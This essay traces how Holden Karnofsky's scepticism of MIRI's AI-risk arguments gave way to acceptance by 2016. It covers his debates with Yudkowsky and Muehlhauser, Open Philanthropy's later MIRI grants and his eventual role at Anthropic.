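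Yudkowsky suggested that the best opportunities might stay open because some important causes sound too strange to attract money. He said he might have supported an unconventional fusion reactor if he had never heard of existential risk, or the economist Paul Romer's special economic zones if global poverty had been his priority. Karnofsky expected most ideas like these to prove unconvincing when he looked into them.

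### The January 2014 meeting

Some of the disagreement was about words. According to MIRI, Karnofsky came to the January 2014 meeting thinking that "existential risk" meant events that would kill everyone more or less immediately. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were using a broader definition, which also included humanity surviving but never leaving Earth. They discovered the difference after about nine pages of transcript. Yudkowsky also realised that he had failed to find Karnofsky's views because he had not searched for "global catastrophic risk".

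Karnofsky preferred that term because he did not think anyone could reliably tell which enormous disasters would end humanity. Muehlhauser and colleagues report that he drew a graph of living standards and human control over the environment, with a line that stayed flat for most of history and shot up after the Industrial Revolution. Nobody fully understands why this happened, so a large enough shock might end the rise for good. Yudkowsky objected that a 90% chance of losing the future is 90 times worse than a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought the probabilities were guesswork. For both bioterrorism and climate change, he drew a large pie for global catastrophe with a tiny slice for extinction, and Yudkowsky did not disagree with either drawing.

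Yudkowsky and Karnofsky did disagree about AI. Yudkowsky expected humanity's success or failure to depend on something unlike anything happening today, such as an AI that improves itself. Karnofsky thought AGI would probably be one of several jumps along the way and was "overwhelmingly likely" to be good.

This affected what they thought of bednets. Karnofsky argued that a richer and healthier world handles emergencies better and frees more people to work on unusual problems. He suggested that if Africa had fewer health problems, Bill Gates might be working on global catastrophes. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky worried that economic growth would speed up the wrong research. Many teams can work on building AI at the same time, but they thought research on Friendliness had to be done in sequence, so faster growth might bring AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. They were much less sure of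 this than of their main claims about AI. Muehlhauser said that if AMF was important to the galaxy, it was because it had helped GiveWell, and Yudkowsky agreed.

Karnofsky also complained that people kept citing "Astronomical Waste" as proof that existential risk was the most important cause, although the essay does not discuss whether the cause is neglected. Yudkowsky agreed that this reasoning "can't possibly be right". Each additional dollar given to a cause does less good, so at some level of spending on existential risk, the next dollar should go to something like AMF. Yudkowsky reread the essay and found nothing incorrect, but he could see why they might all wish Bostrom had added that charities explicitly focused on existential risk are not necessarily the best way to reduce it.

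AMF itself had more money than it could use at the time. GiveWell had directed $10.6 million to it since late 2011, but AMF had not managed to arrange a net distribution large enough to spend most of this. In November 2013, GiveWell therefore stopped recommending further donations (*Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)*, 2013). So when the three men spoke, GiveWell was not recommending the charity they all used as the safe choice.

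Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to address bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI. "I mean, less than Good Ventures has", Karnofsky replied. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it worked closely with GiveWell. Karnofsky called existential risks "a great opportunity" without nearly enough funding, though he wanted to examine other causes before deciding how neglected these risks were. This is consistent with his advice to small donors, because a foundation can pay people to learn things that a donor with two hours a year doesn't have time to learn.

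### How much should a big number count?

All three men rejected Pascal's mugging as a way to choose a cause, but they disagreed about what to do instead. One of Karnofsky's colleagues believed that GiveWell could not affect the far future and should relieve suffering now. In an ordinary expected-value calculation, any theory with vastly more lives at stake would outweigh the colleague's view. Karnofsky gave the two views something closer to equal weight.

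Yudkowsky compared this to Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which theories have votes according to how likely they are. He said it protected people from Pascal's mugging but might work badly if everybody did it. Suppose a ticket pays you $1 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing someone else $1 million. Each ticket does $10 of damage on average, but people who ignore small probabilities will all buy one. Karnofsky answered that he treated reliable probabilities differently from unreliable ones. This distinction deals with the ticket, whose odds everybody knows, but helps less with AI, where nobody had reliable odds. Yudkowsky added that the ticket did not worry him much, because he gave AI more than a 50% chance of being decisive and so did not consider it a small risk.

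Karnofsky explained his approach more fully that June in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He compared a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research towards space colonisation. In "sequence thinking", the donor puts everything into one calculation. The donor might cut the estimate for the space charity by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer vaccines, and by 95% because vaccine charities have a better record. These cuts leave 1/8,000 of the original estimate, but the space charity still comes out ahead if that estimate was large enough.

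In "cluster thinking", the donor looks at the choice from several perspectives and limits the influence of the unreliable ones, however large the numbers they produce. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another then counts no more than a shaky argument that it is 10 times better. This protects donors from invented numbers, but they will miss some opportunities that really are 100,000 times better. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was better for discovering such opportunities and cluster thinking was better for deciding what to do.

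Yudkowsky thought that Karnofsky's distrust of unfamiliar arguments could also justify a donor's refusal to switch from the local symphony to a deworming charity. Karnofsky said he could "completely see that" and was not totally sure the symphony's donors were wrong. But he had been to Africa and seen a lot of data about it, and the case for the far future seemed to him to depend much more on thought experiments.

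### Beckstead's objection

One of those thought experiments concerned the value of creating new people. In January, Karnofsky compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it. He would very much like the dirt cleaned off, but he did not think a painting a thousand times larger would be a thousand times better. Similarly, a vast happy civilisation might be worth only three times as much as a happy one of seven billion people.

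Beckstead argued in the follow-up that the case for the long term does not depend on this. Managing climate change badly, or building a slightly flawed AI, might make the future 1% worse forever. If the future civilisation is big enough, that loss could outweigh everything a donor achieves in the present, even if creating a life is worth far less than saving one.

Karnofsky agreed that this made the far future important, but he thought it weakened the case for concentrating on existential risk. He argued that if 1% improvements matter so much, then general progress matters too, and AMF looks better. Beckstead accepted this shift in emphasis. Yudkowsky asked how AMF would make the long-term future 1% better. Karnofsky guessed that a world that was 1% better would handle whatever strange transition was coming 1% better, and admitted that he had not thought about it much. A reader of Beckstead's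 post found this incoherent, since Karnofsky seemed much more confident in AMF. The criticism is fair if AMF is meant as a plan for the far future, but Karnofsky was advising donors who had no such plan.

Karnofsky also said that Bostrom's enormous numbers rarely changed his conclusions. He could value preventing extinction at about five times the current population and still reach most of the same conclusions. Beckstead first replied that this valuation would make refuges, shelters where some people could survive a global disaster, look obviously foolish. Later he did the calculation. With 10 billion people, extinction would count as 50 billion deaths. If the risk is 1% and a $1 billion refuge removes a thousandth of that risk, the refuge saves the equivalent of 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. Beckstead doubted that real refuges would work that well, but he withdrew his claim. The example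 supports Karnofsky, because the result depends more on how well refuges work than on whether the future holds billions of people or 10^50.

Beckstead made a better point, which was that a decision can imply a probability even if the person deciding never considered it. Suppose that a 10% chance of a hugely successful new product would make Apple's shares worth buying. An investor who bets against Apple because its chief executive seems poor has implicitly put the chance below 10%, even if the investor never thought about the product. Donors who choose AMF similarly commit themselves to some view of MIRI's chances. Beckstead recalled Karnofsky saying that he accepted whatever probability his decision implied but did not begin with the probability.

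### How far Karnofsky had already moved

By early 2014, Karnofsky expected the best giving opportunity to look more like MIRI, or like charter cities (new cities with their own rules), than like AMF. But he did not know which opportunity that was, and he thought AMF was better than a random guess. He accepted that AGI might arrive within 50 years. He was less sure that it would shatter the world, but thought he would very likely come to see this as a good hypothesis for philanthropy. He had the least confidence in MIRI's specific view of what the risks would be and what skills people would need to deal with them.

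Karnofsky told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that they were probably "onto something important" that called for some kind of action. He also thought he would very likely end up promoting MIRI or something at least as weird. His rule was that donors should give to what they understand until they understand more, and GiveWell now had the money and staff to learn more.

Muehlhauser ended the e-mail conversation by saying he would be surprised if Karnofsky, after more than 1,000 hours investigating global catastrophic risks, came away with a radically different picture from MIRI's. He was increasingly confident that Karnofsky would decide AI and biosecurity were bigger problems than asteroids, climate change and nuclear security.

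## What changed his mind about AI risk by 2016, and what followed?

Many of Karnofsky's doubts about MIRI arose because hardly any of the people who knew most about AI said it had found one of the most important problems in the world. He reasoned that if it had, some of them would say so. In his 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, he recalled that in 2012 he took this to mean that the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to engage, but that by 2016 he had decided there were no such experts.

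### The argument from silence

Karnofsky and colleagues discussed this inference at length in the e-mails of early 2014. Karnofsky called expert endorsement one of the best ways to judge a long technical argument without studying it for years. This was why he felt safe rejecting a get-rich-quick scheme if nobody smart he knew had endorsed it, even when he could not find a flaw in it. MIRI had existed for a long time and its claims were very important if true, so he counted the lack of endorsements as evidence against it. The impressive technical people he had met through GiveWell also thought MIRI's arguments were wrong.

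This way of judging depends on who counts as smart. Karnofsky thought MIRI's fans relied on the smartest people they knew, who were often other LessWrong readers. Most of the people who agreed with MIRI seemed unreasonable to him. He admitted the difference was partly self-reinforcing, since the fans spent a lot of time together and he had deliberately limited his contact with them.

Muehlhauser thought outsiders had good reason to be sceptical. They could not spend 5,000 hours learning about AI, forecasting and moral philosophy, so they would fall back on quick questions:

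- Do accomplished academics in AI or technology forecasting seem to agree with MIRI?
- Do its researchers have normal credentials?
- Have even the most capable people shown that they can figure out this kind of thing?
- Does MIRI submit its arguments to peer review?
- Does MIRI know why academics disagree, and does it describe their views fairly and explain why its own are better?

He thought the answer to all five questions was mostly no. But he thought Yudkowsky had little reason to defer to AI researchers, who had mostly made snap judgments about a subject they had never studied. Because MIRI did badly on the quick questions, academics did not take it seriously enough to study the subject.

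Karnofsky replied that this all sounded right to him, except that he saw it less as a public relations problem and more as a chance for MIRI to learn from outsiders. So by early 2014 he had already largely accepted a good explanation for the silence. If academics ignored MIRI because it looked unpromising from a distance, their silence was weak evidence about its arguments. Later in the same conversation, he still counted the silence against MIRI.

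Yudkowsky answered by separating three claims: that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, is coming and will kill us if we get it wrong; that the world is not on track to handle it; and that MIRI's work is relevant to fixing that. He suspected that Karnofsky's technical contacts mainly rejected the second claim, because they thought a fairly straightforward effort would make AI safe. He also thought Karnofsky would care less about endorsements if he had a lower opinion of academia. Karnofsky agreed that much of academia was dysfunctional, but still thought MIRI should have won over some very smart academics by then if it was right.

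### From San Francisco to Puerto Rico

Karnofsky said he began to change his mind when GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013 and he met more people who worked on AI and machine learning. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues had no interest in MIRI's topics, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

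In January 2014 his team began a "shallow investigation", a first look at whether the cause deserved more attention, and talked to a few AI researchers. That June he wrote that he was trying to find out whether people had good reasons for leaving the problem alone. He guessed that they did not, and hoped to make it a priority if he was right.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it received a lot of positive attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving a powerful AI goals that fit human values. Karnofsky's friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their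 colleagues.

He also read the critics, including some AI researchers, and did not find them convincing. In 2012 he had guessed that experts ignored MIRI because of something like his distinction between tools and agents. None of the researchers he read made such an argument, even though they now had a popular book to use it against.

Open Philanthropy then paused its investigation to wait for a conference on AI safety, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held in Puerto Rico in early 2015. Karnofsky thought the open letter that followed was too broad to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But the reports he heard from the conference, along with everything else he knew, convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist.

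Two other changes made him more sympathetic. He lost some confidence in tool AI as he learned about deep learning and reinforcement learning, and MIRI had become better run and more focused since his critique.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no field, academic or otherwise, was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks from advanced AI. The risks combine technical and social questions, match no obvious near-term problem, and belong to no particular branch of computer science. In the longer essay, he added that he knew nobody who had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

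### Did arguments or other people's reactions persuade him?

Some made-up numbers illustrate what changed. Suppose the experts are 80% likely to say nothing if MIRI is wrong, but only 10% likely to say nothing if it is right. Their silence then favours MIRI being wrong by eight to one. But if the supposed experts have never thought about the question, they may be 80% likely to say nothing in both cases, so their silence is no evidence either way.

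This only removes a reason to doubt MIRI. Karnofsky already had some reasons to believe MIRI, though, because he had seen the basic logic of its case since 2007. He had not trusted his own judgment of the case while he thought better-informed people rejected it.

By his own account, the biggest factor was how other people reacted to *Superintelligence*. He had known its arguments for years, and in the e-mails he doubted that reading every word of the book would change his position. He had expected a particular reaction to it, and the opposite happened, which was a fair test of his theory about what experts think. He also had to judge the critics' arguments for himself, because if he had deferred to credentials, a few hostile AI researchers could have confirmed his old view.

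Yudkowsky gave a less charitable explanation in the e-mails, telling Karnofsky that he trusted his "absurdity heuristic" too much and rejected ideas because they sounded silly. Many of Karnofsky's early contacts around MIRI had said the same. In 2016 Karnofsky acknowledged that this may have been a factor, even a major one. But he said he had worried about it at the time and that his conscious reasons were different. He thought that when people with few achievements use a short argument to reach a very strange conclusion, they have usually missed something.

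Yudkowsky's explanation also fits what happened next. Ideas that Karnofsky had found easy to set aside became harder to dismiss when an Oxford philosopher wrote a book about them and public figures praised it. How much this affected Karnofsky can't be determined from his memories of his own reasoning, and neither can the influence of his social circle, which he called a relatively minor factor. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

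### Effective altruism and feedback loops

Karnofsky had also changed his mind about the people who introduced him to AI risk. Many of them became part of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to do as much good as possible. He had always enjoyed their way of talking, but his enjoyment worried him because they seemed to have accomplished little, so he had tried to become more like successful people outside the community.

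By 2016 he saw effective altruists as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group. He had found that very successful people were often too busy to think carefully about subjects like the long-term risks of AI. The January 2014 meeting had helped convince him that MIRI's leaders were not relying on Pascal's mugging, because they gave positive arguments that their key scenarios had a 1%, 10% or higher chance of happening. Open Philanthropy had also investigated other causes popular in the community, such as farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, and found them outstanding.

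There is some risk of double counting here. Karnofsky trusted the arguments about AI more because his opinion of effective altruists had improved, partly because they had noticed AI early. He said that the changes had driven each other. The other causes give some independent support, although several of the people judging them at Open Philanthropy were also effective altruists.

The third change was about "feedback loops", in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust and try again. In 2007 Karnofsky thought reasoning without feedback was extremely unreliable. Research on the safety of machines that do not exist yet gets very little feedback, so he had a general reason to doubt it.

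Reading history made him less strict. His team looked at 100 claimed successes in philanthropy, and he was surprised by how impressive many were and how little feedback some had involved. Bell Labs and the American defence research agency DARPA had produced a lot of value with little competition or accountability. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had used fairly simple reasoning to support equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts, long before most people agreed.

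This evidence is suggestive but comes from a biased sample. People remember Bentham partly because later generations came to share his views, and they have forgotten many others who reasoned confidently to bad conclusions. Karnofsky knew about this problem and looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own fields. He found fewer than he expected, but famous scientists are an unusual group too. He came to see some room for speculative projects, but still thought many effective altruists gave too little weight to feedback.

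### How mistaken did he think he had been?

Karnofsky did not think that he both should have and easily could have changed his mind faster. He remembered changing it gradually in response to new observations, and could not point to a logical fallacy or a dishonest motive that he had suddenly noticed. He accepted that others had educated themselves better with similar effort and had rationally disagreed with him.

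That verdict seems a little generous. He also wrote that he hoped to recognise the next promising cause faster, and that he would investigate strange ideas more readily and give less weight to a lack of expert support. In 2012 he could have asked more AI researchers what they thought, and he might have learned that many had no considered view. But GiveWell had other work to do, and he had mostly been studying MIRI in his own time.

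He stood by his 2014 advice that people with very little time could reasonably give to GiveWell's top charities. He also still opposed betting on an idea just because it was logical and had no obvious flaws. He was not certain he had been right to change his mind, and would not necessarily call readers who still held his old views unreasonable.

### Open Philanthropy's money

After the Puerto Rico conference, Karnofsky was still unsure whether AI safety needed his help, because Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research and other funders might have found the same evidence convincing. During 2015 Open Philanthropy helped to fund the institute's grant programme and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. Karnofsky also changed his mind about how soon AI might transform society, which made the cause more appealing to him. In 2016 he argued that AI safety was an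 outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

Muehlhauser was largely right in predicting that Karnofsky would end up with roughly MIRI's picture of global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy made AI and biosecurity focus areas. Its website still listed both in 2025, with no separate programmes for asteroids, climate change or nuclear security. Karnofsky did not necessarily think those problems were smaller, because Open Philanthropy also considered how much money a cause already had.

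On 6 September 2016, the day Karnofsky published his summary, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. The grant came with a long, unflattering explanation. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best recent papers or results, all from a theoretical research programme called Agent Foundations. The reviewers included eight outside academics and four technical advisers, among them Amodei and Steinhardt from the October 2013 meeting. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

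Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the programme had little potential compared with other research it might fund. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI through deep learning within 20 years. (Developers did build the leading AI systems of 2026 with deep learning.)

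Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a grant because it wanted to recognise that MIRI had described the value alignment problem early and in detail. It also thought the grant might bring more researchers into the field, and it did not fully trust its own review. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, so it was still difficult to find a judge who was both informed and independent.

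Open Philanthropy could see a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. One reservation was that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it. If so, MIRI had helped cause the silence that Karnofsky once held against its arguments.

The later grants for general support were larger:

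| Awarded | Amount | Period | Main explanation for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Substantial value in MIRI, but strong reservations about its research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very positive outside review, and less worry about appearing to endorse MIRI |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including money added that November | 2 years | Combined judgments of a committee |
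| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Combined judgments of a committee |

These add up to about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 to help programmers move into AI safety. MIRI (2020) expected the 2020 grant and the remaining 2019 money to cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came through a partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

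Open Philanthropy increased its support without accepting MIRI's approach. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that the research might be extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy said in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), and again in 2020, that its view of the basic pros and cons was similar to before.

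Expert endorsement still mattered a great deal. One favourable review helped raise MIRI's support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. This reviewer had examined the work, whereas in 2012 Karnofsky had been guessing at the reasons of people who probably had not. By then Open Philanthropy accepted that the danger was real and that too few people were working on it, but it still had doubts about MIRI's proposed solution.

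### Karnofsky's later work

Berger (2024) announced in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* that Karnofsky, who had helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023, was leaving in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Karnofsky explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was no longer doing much grantmaking and would study which AI capabilities might increase the risk of a global catastrophe. According to LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky*, he joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had joined him in questioning MIRI's strategy in 2013. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits Karnofsky with leading development of the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The new version dropped many earlier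 commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. In the discussion of his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky said his hopes for such commitments had always depended more on government policy than on companies pausing voluntarily. One commenter complained that people were overlooking his financial interest in Anthropic through his wife. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Yudkowsky as saying he had never had the "tiniest credence" in the policy.
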